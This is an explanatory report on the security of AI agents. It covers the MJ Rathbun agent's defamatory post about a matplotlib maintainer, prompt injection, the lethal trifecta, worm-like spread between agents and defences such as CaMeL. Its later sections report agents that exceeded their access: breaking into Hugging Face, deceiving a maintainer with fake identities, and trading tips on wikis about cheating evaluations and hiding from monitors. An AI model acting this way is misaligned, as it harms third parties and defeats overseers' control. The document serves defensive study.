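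An automation service carries out rules that a user has set up between other services, such as copying each new spreadsheet row into a team chat, and it holds its own credentials for those services. An assistant that can edit the spreadsheet can therefore post in the chat. If it can also edit the rules, it can act on anything the developer has connected to the automation service, though her harness lists only one connection. Revoking the assistant's own access to the chat would not stop these posts, because the automation service sends them with its own credential.

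An agent may also register new accounts. If the developer's assistant opens one on a service it can both read and write to, it gains ten paths. A second account on another such service adds 12 and a third adds 14, bringing the total to 56. Signing up can be easy. An agent needed only an unverified X account to join Moltbook, as the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. These accounts are hard for the operator to revoke, because the operator may not know they exist and has no password for them.

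### Posting in public

If the assistant deletes a calendar entry, the developer suffers the consequences, and she knows whose assistant did it. A public post can harm people who have never dealt with her or agreed to take part in anything she set up. If the account doesn't carry her name, they cannot ask her to correct the post.

A post is also harder to undo than most other actions. Search engines index it and other sites copy or quote it, so deleting the original doesn't remove it everywhere. Other agents may find it when asked to research the person it mentions. Some of this happened after an agent published an attack on Shambaugh in February 2026.

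### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. Like many open-source projects, matplotlib had received a surge of poor contributions from people using coding agents. The maintainers therefore required every new contribution to have a person behind it who could show that they understood the code.

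Shambaugh had found a small change that would make the library faster. He measured the gain and wrote up the solution, which took him longer than making the change would have. He left the coding undone because the project keeps such tasks for newcomers who want to learn. Willison (2026) reports that this one was labeled "Good first issue".

An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted the change from the GitHub account crabby-rathbun and described what followed in a blog post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). The agent had found three places in the code where the change was safe and measured a 36% drop in running time, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the submission, explaining that the task was meant for human contributors.

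The agent then used GitHub's command-line program to search Shambaugh's past work. It found at least seven accepted speed improvements, including one of 25%, and accused him of hypocrisy by comparing that gain with its own of 36%. According to Shambaugh, it also searched the wider internet for personal information about him. It published a post of about 1,100 words that attributed his decision to prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. It then commented on the closed submission with a link to the post. The first link was wrong, so it deleted the comment and posted another.

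In *Two Hours of War*, the agent listed what it had done, including making the attack a permanent public record. It planned to watch for Shambaugh's response and perhaps appeal to the other maintainers. It later apologised in the GitHub discussion and in a new blog post, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects. The maintainers eventually concluded that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone.

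Each step used an ordinary GitHub function. GitHub hosted the code, the discussion and the agent's blog, so it could see more of this episode than a single service usually can. But it could not see the agent's instructions, or whether a person had just sent the agent a message.

### The operator's statement

The agent's operator came forward anonymously later in February and called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. On the operator's instructions, the agent had set up scheduled jobs to check for mentions on GitHub, look for projects, submit code and answer comments.

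The operator had also told the agent to create a website and blog often about its work, including its dealings with people on GitHub. The blog let the operator follow the agent's work without getting messages from it. When the agent did report a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

This arrangement kept the operator's personal data away from the agent, but it did not protect Shambaugh. The agent was allowed to publish without review, and a post about a rejected submission was within the literal terms of its instructions.

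The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The same passage contains the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is probably a slip for "did not", since the statements before and after it are denials. The operator also admitted that when the agent reported the hostile reaction, they replied only that it should act more professionally. The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes an apology that applied only if the experiment had harmed Shambaugh.

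The statement included the agent's persona file, SOUL.md. The file describes the agent as a programming god and instructs it to hold strong opinions, never back down when it is right, and champion free speech. The only rule against harm is a crude one-line instruction not to be unpleasant or leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file is. It does not tell the agent to attack anyone, and it contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to bypass models' safety training.

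### How much a person was involved

No outsider has established whether the agent decided on its own to attack Shambaugh. He estimated a 75% chance that it wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. As the target, he may be biased, but he published the evidence on each side.

GitHub data show activity at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to that Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh thought the research and long posts came too fast for a person working by hand, and their style was typical of a language model. The operator's statement, by contrast, has spelling mistakes and a more rambling argument.

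This is good evidence that software did the work, but much weaker evidence that it did so without instructions. An operator could have sent an instruction in a few seconds at any point in those 59 hours. The public data cover only what the agent did on GitHub. Nobody has verified the operator's identity, and the statement and the persona file could be made up. Someone also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within a couple of hours of the story spreading, which offered a way to profit from the attention, though Shambaugh thinks strangers created it.

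The agent's own remarks don't settle the matter either. It wrote in one comment that its operator had told it, after the incident, not to waste effort arguing with maintainers, but it also appeared to claim there that it had deployed itself and given itself that advice. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called it an "alleged AI agent" and recalled that much of the activity on Moltbook had come from people posing as agents.

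If the agent did act without direction, it is also unclear how it came to have that persona. Some lines of SOUL.md contain errors that look human, while others read like a model's writing, and OpenClaw's default version of the file includes text inviting the agent to revise it. The operator did not know when the lines about not standing down and free speech were added or changed, and said that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote some of the file, the agent altered it, and the altered file led to the attack.

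### How the post spread

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side. They came mostly from places that linked directly to the agent's blog, while people who had read his account or the full GitHub discussion tended to support him. These are his impressions, not a systematic count, but they fit his explanation that checking every claim in a long post takes far more effort than writing it.

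The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed several quotations to Shambaugh that he had never said or written. His site blocked AI systems, and he guessed that the journalists had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it made some up when it could not open the page. Ars Technica admitted that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations and withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. The block may also have unintentionally kept chatbots from reading his reply when asked about the dispute, while they could still read the attack on him.

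He worried in particular that a future employer might ask a chatbot to assess his application, and that the chatbot might find the post and report that he is prejudiced. When he tried having chatbots research the case, their safety filters often ended the conversation. He did not expect open models running on people's own computers to block such research.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account became inactive on GitHub. He asked GitHub not to delete the account so the evidence would stay public. An archived copy of the withdrawn Ars Technica article, with the invented quotations, was still online when he wrote about it.

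## How text read on one service can steer actions on another

A stranger would normally need the developer's password to send email from her account. But her assistant already has a working credential for her mail, and it reads a forum where anyone can post. If a forum post can change what the assistant does next, the stranger can send mail in her name without logging in. In this kind of prompt injection, the forum stores an odd post and the mail provider receives a valid request.

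### Why a model may follow a stranger's text

A model receives a stranger's forum post and the developer's request as parts of one sequence of tokens. The harness can mark which parts came from outside, and the model has learned to give such marks some weight, but nothing forces it to respect them. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that models cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from. Models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but they may also follow instructions that someone else put there.

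Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Websites used to insert visitors' text directly into database commands, so a visitor could type something that changed the command. Programmers solved this by fixing the command's structure first and supplying the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as part of the command. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, explain that this solution does not work for prompt injection because English, unlike a database language, has no grammar that separates commands from data.

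Training makes models more resistant, but an attacker can keep trying, which on a public forum just means posting again. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

Newer models resist these attacks better. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three of its models running in Claude Code's auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which ordinary-looking setup instructions name a malicious software package. The result also doesn't rule out rare failures. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%,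 and repeated attempts at one scenario are probably not independent.

A chatbot without tools that follows planted text gives its user a bad answer, while an agent with access to other services can act on the text in those services. Two of the assistant's six sources, the forum and the news site, are on the open web. The assistant can write to four services, so 8 of its 20 cross-service paths start on the open web.

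In 2026, an attack on the coding tool Cline spread from GitHub to NPM, a registry where programmers publish software packages. Cline's developers used an AI bot to sort issue reports on GitHub. According to AgentWiki's *lethal trifecta*, a prompt injection in the title of one report led to the theft of NPM credentials and then to the release of a malicious package. The attacker didn't need an account with special rights on either service.

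### The confused deputy

Computer security researchers named this problem decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and the compiler also had permission to write to system files that ordinary users could not change. When one user named the billing file, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write to that file.

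A University of Texas lecture, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler could write to the user's directory on the user's behalf and to the billing file on the system's behalf. When it opened a file, it had no way to indicate whose authority it was using.

The case convinced Hardy that computers needed capabilities, tokens that both identify an object and grant the right to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a token for the output file, and he had none for the billing file. In Miller and Shapiro's example, `cat` follows the same principle by receiving opened files instead of file names.

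The assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It uses the developer's credentials, and strangers can put requests in the text it reads. If it forwards the developer's mail to a stranger, the mail provider checks the token and finds it valid. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised.

Capabilities are harder to apply to the assistant than to the compiler, which received one file name in a known place. The assistant gets names, addresses and requests mixed together in prose, and the developer may well want it to use an address it finds there. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem between agents. An agent with few permissions can send a message to an agent with more permissions, which acts on it as if it were ordinary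 work.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for when an injection can steal data. An agent is exposed if it has access to private data, reads content an attacker could have written, and can send information out. The developer's assistant meets all three conditions because it reads her mail and calendar, reads a public forum, and can send messages and publish posts.

An attack can succeed even when an agent is connected to only one service. A mailbox, for example, contains private messages, receives mail from strangers and can send mail to anyone. A stranger could email the agent a request to forward the user's password-reset messages. Willison writes that when companies learned of such vulnerabilities in their products, they usually blocked the route by which data could be sent out. A user who combines tools from several companies has no one to do this for them.

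A request to read a web page can also send data, because the address can contain information, which whoever runs the website receives. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had obtained a user's name, home city and employer from Claude, even though the model only opened web pages. Anthropic had limited which addresses the model could open, but one kind of permitted link left a gap, which the company has since closed. The count of 20 paths leaves out leaks of this kind because it treats the forum and the news site as read-only.

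OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, restricts outgoing requests with fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. ChatGPT can still read prompt injections in this mode, so planted text can still distort an answer. Willison inferred that ChatGPT's default settings did not protect robustly against a determined attacker.

The trifecta describes data theft, but an injection can also do other kinds of harm. It could make an agent that holds no private data delete files or publish a false accusation. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* therefore uses broader conditions: the agent has authority over something valuable, reads text that outsiders can influence, and can affect things outside itself.

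In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent and found two conventional software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). But an attacker who combined them with text that hijacked the agent could control the computer systems available to that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, so that success rate doesn't apply to the product today.

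### What strangers wrote on Moltbook

Moltbook gave researchers a large sample of text that agents read on a schedule. *When Agents Talk* covers 228,684 posts published by about 39,500 accounts between 28 January and 13 February 2026. A language model classified each post, and a cybersecurity specialist reviewed the ones it marked as malicious.

The classifier labeled 18.28% of the posts harmful, but most of these did not contain a technical attack. It labeled 12.88% of all posts as manipulative rhetoric, a category the researchers warn may be too broad for the way agents talk. Another 3.7% were toxic, and only 1.48%, or 3,378 posts, were explicitly malicious. The malicious posts included attempts to collect credentials, instructions to run commands on the agent's machine and offers to route its model traffic through an unknown server, but also ordinary investment scams.

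Malicious posts often appeared in discussions about tools and automation, where an agent might reasonably look for instructions, so an owner could not avoid them by keeping her agent out of a few bad communities.

A few people produced much of the harmful material. Two campaigns on 31 January, probably run by one operator, produced 7,179 posts, 4,999 of them in a single minute. If the classifier marked all these posts as harmful, they made up about a sixth of the harmful posts. One campaign included text that imitated system instructions and directed agents to upvote posts and follow accounts. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) cites a separate assessment that flagged 506 injections in the site's first 72 hours, most of them from one actor.

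These figures measure what malicious posts agents could have read. The researchers did not try to find out how many agents followed them, and the data would be the same whether every agent did or none did. But an agent that does follow a malicious post can spread the attack beyond Moltbook. Tran points out that the attacker may gain whatever permissions the agent already had, including access to its owner's inbox, calendar and files.

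One post can also have a lasting effect. Irregular describes how an OpenClaw agent could copy an instruction from Moltbook into HEARTBEAT.md, a checklist that the agent used to read at every heartbeat. On later runs, the instruction would appear to come from the owner. Checklist entries were also short, so they left out context that might have led the model to treat them as suspicious. Irregular does not report a case in which this happened. OpenClaw has since retired the file, but the same risk applies to the other standing files and job notes that the agent can edit.

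### Spread from one agent to another

Planted text that enters an agent's standing instructions can also direct the agent to pass that text on. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this with unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network. An infected agent tried to persuade a second agent to save an instruction in its own configuration. A trial counted as a success only if the second agent saved the text, carried out a planted command after a restart, and then passed the text on in a later conversation.

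Across 2,250 trials with five open-weight models, 63% succeeded. The rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Infected agents could talk to a target for up to eight turns and make up to three attempts. The extra attempts raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate from 54% after the first to 78% after all three.

How the planted command reached the agent mattered more than its content. The attack succeeded in 82% of trials when the text arrived in a skill from a marketplace, compared with 55% through a direct message and 51% through a web page. In separate tests of up to five successive infections, chains that used skills averaged 4.8 infections. Chains that used direct messages averaged 3.0, because each model reworded the text and made its instructions vaguer.

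Zhang and colleagues also tested safeguards with four of the models. Written rules in the agent's own files helped somewhat. General advice to be careful reduced the attacks' success rate from 65% to 55%, and an explicit ban on changing its own files at an outsider's request brought it to 37%. When the rules failed, the model had usually read both the ban and the planted text in the same file and given them equal authority.

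The controls built into OpenClaw had clearer effects:

| Control | Agent saved the text | Planted command ran | Agent passed the text on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Limits on which commands may run | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox for all tools | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When only its commands were limited, the agent did not run the planted command but still spread the text to others. The sandbox worked because it kept the agent's file changes in a temporary container and discarded them when the session ended, but it would also discard changes the owner wanted to keep. The zero results apply only to infections that have to survive a restart, not to injections that do their harm within one session.

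Few operators seem to use these controls. Of 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files the researchers found on GitHub in April 2026, three limited commands and none turned on the sandbox. Fifty-one required a login to contact the agent, which keeps strangers from giving it orders directly but not from writing something it will read. People who publish their settings may not be typical, and many of the files were templates.

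Spread in the real world would probably be slower than in the tests, because agents would have other messages to process and a person might notice a strange request. Zhang and colleagues' projection for 40,000 agents assumes that each infected agent reaches five others per round of contact. At a 63% success rate, each infected agent would infect about three others per round at the start (5 × 0.63 = 3.15). The result depends heavily on the number of contacts, which the researchers did not measure.

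### Separating reading from acting

The developer could divide the work between two agents. One would read the forum and the news site and have no permission to write to any service. The other would keep access to mail, the calendar, the code host and the social account. It would have 4×4 − 4 = 12 cross-service paths, none of which starts at the forum or the news site.

This protection depends on how information gets from one agent to the other. If the reading agent shows its notes only to the developer, she has to copy anything useful into a request, so she must step in partway through the login-bug errand. If it sends its notes straight to the other agent, they can include a planted instruction, and all eight removed paths exist again, each with one extra step.

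Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of three abilities in one session: to process untrusted input, to access sensitive systems or private data, and to change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, for example with human approval.

The rule removes a condition that an attack needs, so it does not rely on the model to recognise an injection. It also lets the developer give one assistant different tools for different jobs. For example, a morning session without access to mail could read the forum and post a public list of known bugs. But the login-bug errand breaks the rule, because the assistant reads a public thread, looks up private addresses and sends mail. Many of the jobs people want an assistant to do need a similar combination of abilities.

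A per-session limit also fails if text carries over between sessions. The assistant might save a planted instruction in its notes while reading the forum, then load those notes the next day in a session with access to mail. To follow the rule, the developer would have to treat the notes as untrusted input too.

A diagram for the rule, described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels every combination of two properties "safe". That label overstates the safety of an agent that reads strangers' text and can post in public. Even if the agent has no secrets to leak, it can still publish something harmful about another person.

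### Planning before reading

Another approach is to have the agent plan its actions before it reads anything from outside. In 2023, Willison proposed a version called the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model receives only the user's request and plans the steps. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts or summarises information, but has no tools.

Suppose the developer asks the agent to email her co-maintainer a summary of this week's forum complaints. The privileged model writes a plan to fetch the threads, get a summary from the quarantined model, and email it to the co-maintainer. One post contains an instruction to send the developer's private mail to a stranger. The privileged model never receives that post, and the quarantined model cannot send anything, so the plan stays the same. The post can still make the summary misleading.

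The pattern leaves a gap if the plan takes an important detail from untrusted text. If the developer asks the assistant to send her meeting notes to the address given in a thread, an attacker who edits the thread can change where the notes go without changing any of the steps she asked for.

CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, adds protection against this. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program, and a separate interpreter runs it. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter labels each value with its sources and who may read it. Before any tool call, it checks these labels against a policy written in ordinary code. If the label on the meeting notes allows only the developer and her co-maintainer to read them, the interpreter will not send them to anyone else's address.

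CaMeL tracks where a message's contents came from, so it can allow one email and refuse another. A sandbox that permits email cannot make this distinction, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted instructions, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for the same model without it. Narisetty and colleagues, who cite these figures, add that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens and that no injection succeeded under its assumptions about the attacker. Someone also has to write the policies. If the developer labels mail as readable by anyone, the interpreter will allow the agent to send it to anyone.

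The privileged model also has to plan for results it cannot see. If a bug report points to a description of the real fault elsewhere, an ordinary agent can go there next. Under CaMeL, the agent can do this only if the plan already allowed for it, which removes some of the flexibility that makes agents useful.

### When several protected agents work together

CaMeL was designed for one agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a coordinating agent assigns work to others. In its example, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on the messaging service Slack. Three agents, all protected by CaMeL, handled the request: one read the database, the coordinator summarised the results, and the third could send both Slack messages and email.

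An instruction planted in the database did not change the first two agents' plans. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. That agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The untrusted text had become trusted when it passed from one agent to the next. The developer would face the same problem if her reader's notes became part of her assistant's instructions.

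The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two parts, one for instructions and one for data with labels that record its origin. The interpreter rejects any request whose instructions depend on a tool's output. The receiving agent's privileged model can refer to the data by name, as in "send the attached summary", without access to its contents.

To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks per model in each configuration:

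| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against individually protected agents exploited the gap between them. Ordinary CaMeL provided most of the benefit in this test, and the two newest models had little to gain because they already resisted nearly all of the attacks. The researchers caution that the absence of successful attacks on GPT-5.5 may reflect the particular attacks tested rather than general immunity.

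On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks without attacks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 points and a further 0.85. Better models seem to cope better with planning in advance, but failing one more task in seven is still a substantial loss for someone whose model already resists most attacks.

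SEAgent, a system from Ji and colleagues, is less restrictive. It labels each tool and agent, for example by sensitivity, and records how information flows between them. If a flow matches a forbidden pattern, the system can block the action or ask the user. SEAgent stopped every attack in the researchers' benchmarks and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. SEAgent lets the agent adapt its plan as it reads, but it relies on someone having listed the dangerous flows.

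### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks, but a real attacker can study a defence and design an attack for it. Narisetty and colleagues report that researchers did this to 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Those defences used filters, special prompts or extra training, so they still relied on a model to recognise malicious text.

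CaMeL and similar systems are harder to attack because fixed code can block an action even when an attacker has gotten the model to attempt it. But Narisetty and colleagues found no standard, independent test of how well these systems withstand attackers who adapt to them.

A small test of Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do, used an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Over three runs, Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, so knowing about the defence did not help. But the test used only one handwritten template, and an attacker who optimised the text automatically might do better. Some attacks still succeeded with Progent in place because a harmful action can fall within the rules.

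Attackers can exploit some weaknesses without writing a cleverer injection. In CaMeL, untrusted text can influence which of the planned branches the program takes. If the plan sends one message when a page contains a certain word and another when it does not, whoever writes the page can choose which message is sent. The CaMeL paper also shows that information can leak through side channels, much like the covert channels in Lampson's confinement problem.

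### Mail, and agents that nobody misled

The split removes the forum and the news site, which are the easiest sources to reach, but the assistant still reads plenty of text from strangers. Anyone can email the developer, file a bug report on her public project or reply to her posts, and many calendars accept invitations from outside. All 12 remaining paths therefore start on a service where a stranger may be able to place text, so the assistant needs protection even from text in the inbox it reads.

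Accepting mail only from approved senders would help, though a trusted colleague can forward a message without noticing what it contains. Labels have a similar weakness. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if the developer pastes a stranger's email into it, the privileged model processes the email as if she had written it. She may paste it in because CaMeL would otherwise stop the assistant from acting on the email.

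These defences also barely address agents that overstep without any planted text. Ji and colleagues define overstepping as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request, which would include such cases, but then assume that agents do it only when an outside attacker prompts them. CaMeL's design prevents outsiders from influencing the plan but similarly assumes that the model writing it can be trusted. Without any injection, the privileged model could respond to the developer's request for more publicity by planning a post about her confidential meeting.

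A label could still prevent that post if someone had marked the meeting as private. It would not have prevented MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh, because the agent used public material and published on its own blog, so there was no private data to protect.

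## Cases in 2026 where agents went beyond what they were given

MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh did not violate the literal wording of its instructions. In cases that became public between July and September 2026, however, agents did things their operators had not meant to allow at all. Agents broke into companies' systems, filled a stranger's wiki with messages to each other, and invented people to deceive a software maintainer. Nearly all of these agents were running in tests or training at AI companies and outside evaluators. Their intended access ranged from the whole internet to none of it.

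### Full internet access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks by asking an agent to obtain something protected inside a cyber range, a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, in which some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous behaviour.

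According to OpenAI (2026), which had a model in the test, each agent had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag, a hidden piece of text that proves success. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. But AISI had not told the agents what they could and could not do on the open internet.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code, and it left prompt injections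 elsewhere for automated systems to pick up.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment built for such code. AISI found no real-world harm, but it concluded that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

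Agents also built on each other's work. One left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents reused them. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another company's agent had left in public, and it registered accounts with outside providers. It also put attack code on a server it had made reachable from the internet, but the setup did not work.

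| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. These percentages are a poor estimate of how often a fresh agent would do the same, because the runs were not independent. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort, and what it left on GitHub may have led later agents to do the same.

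No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox, which isolated the agents from AISI's other systems as intended. But the agents had permission to use the internet, so the sandbox could not protect a maintainer on GitHub from them. AISI had meant them to attack only the simulated networks, but they could reach every service that would accept a message or a new account from them.

### Access meant only for reading

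For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents left messages for each other on DseWiki, a German wiki about programming. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found more than 15,000 edits by agents there. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts, on a wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

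The agents exchanged advice on cheating in their evaluation tasks, hacking, and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. About half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page so the others could continue.

According to Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, the researchers believe OpenAI had given the agents demanding research questions and let them search the web for answers, but not post anything. OpenAI has not publicly explained how or why its agents came to use other people's sites. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company classified the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning the models did not follow their developers' intentions.

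If the researchers are right, giving an agent only a reading tool does not make its access read-only. The agents still found older wikis and other sites where they could leave text. The count of 20 cross-service paths for the developer's assistant assumes that it can only read the forum and the news site. If either site would store text sent through a reading tool, the assistant has more than 20 paths, and the developer could not tell from her harness's list of tools.

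Investigators disagree about how many other sites the agents used. Reuters reviewed six sets of findings, and everyone its reporters spoke to put the number above ten. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 sites, while Sydney Von Arx, whose group had found the activity on DseWiki, counted 23. They looked for text, usernames and obscure questions that also appeared on the German wiki, and traced some of the activity to Microsoft infrastructure that OpenAI sometimes uses. These methods would miss agents that wrote about something else under other names. Reuters could not verify every claim, and Von Arx thinks all the counts are incomplete.

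The sites the agents reached included personal websites, a hobbyist site about text-editing software and a chemistry wiki set up by a high school teacher. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports nearly 30 edits on the chemistry wiki. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Reuters describes the behaviour as closer to spam than to hacking, but DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up.

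The software developer Kenneth DeGraff found that the same agents had searched the web for exposed API keys and used those keys to get data from an FBI crime statistics site. The statistics were public, and the researchers stressed that the agents had only got around a restriction on bots. The agents then exposed one user's access key. They requested a single news address at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, and their queries, which included the key, appeared in a log that anyone could read.

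### Internet access left on by mistake

In one set of tests, Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but according to OpenAI, a misconfiguration had left it on. The models had to find hidden information by attacking a fictional target, and in one test the target had the same name as a real website. The model broke into that website, apparently through a basic security flaw, and used credentials it found to operate the site. As of early August, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data.

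This agent appears to have attacked a real site because it mistook it for part of the simulation. A model that strictly followed its instructions might well have done the same, since the site's name matched the target in the prompt and Irregular had told the agent that it couldn't reach anything outside the simulation. In AISI's case, by contrast, no reading of the task required the agent to deceive a maintainer.

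Irregular also reported related incidents from the same testing environment involving other AI companies. AISI sees its own incidents, OpenAI's, and recent ones reported by Anthropic as a sign that agents in research settings may cause harm by going beyond what they are authorised to do.

### No internet access

The most severe case began in tests where OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet. In July 2026, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was testing the model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and use a weakness in software to retrieve a flag.

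The agents ran in sandboxes without internet access, but they could install software from a package server inside OpenAI's network. During training in May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on this server asking whether another agent could upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. Agents also began to reach the internet through the server, which had a connection. OpenAI rebuilt the server after heavy agent activity caused an outage in early July, but agents soon found a new way to leave messages and another way to reach the internet. The rest of this account draws on OpenAI's technical report and is arranged by organisation.

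| Dates in July | Organisation | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | An open-source project | Read its public page for tracking faults |
| 9 to 13 | A storage platform that OpenAI does not name | Used a customer's account, whose credential had been exposed on the internet, to hold files, other credentials and attack code |
| From 9 | A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company | Took control of the customer's application and sent requests to other services from it |
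| 10 to 13 | Hugging Face | Used 14 exposed user credentials, then took control of parts of its production systems |
| 13 to 19 | OpenAI | Gained administrator access to a research cluster |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also published some private data in public datasets on the site. Modal's own platform remained secure, since the agents controlled only one customer's application. OpenAI treats the attack on its own cluster as separate because that attack did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach.

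In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agents had permission to contact only the package server, but the server could contact the internet, and the agents made it do so for them. At each organisation they reached, they then found something to use on the next. The exposed credentials let them into Hugging Face as ordinary users, and the production credentials they found inside gave them access that no user has.

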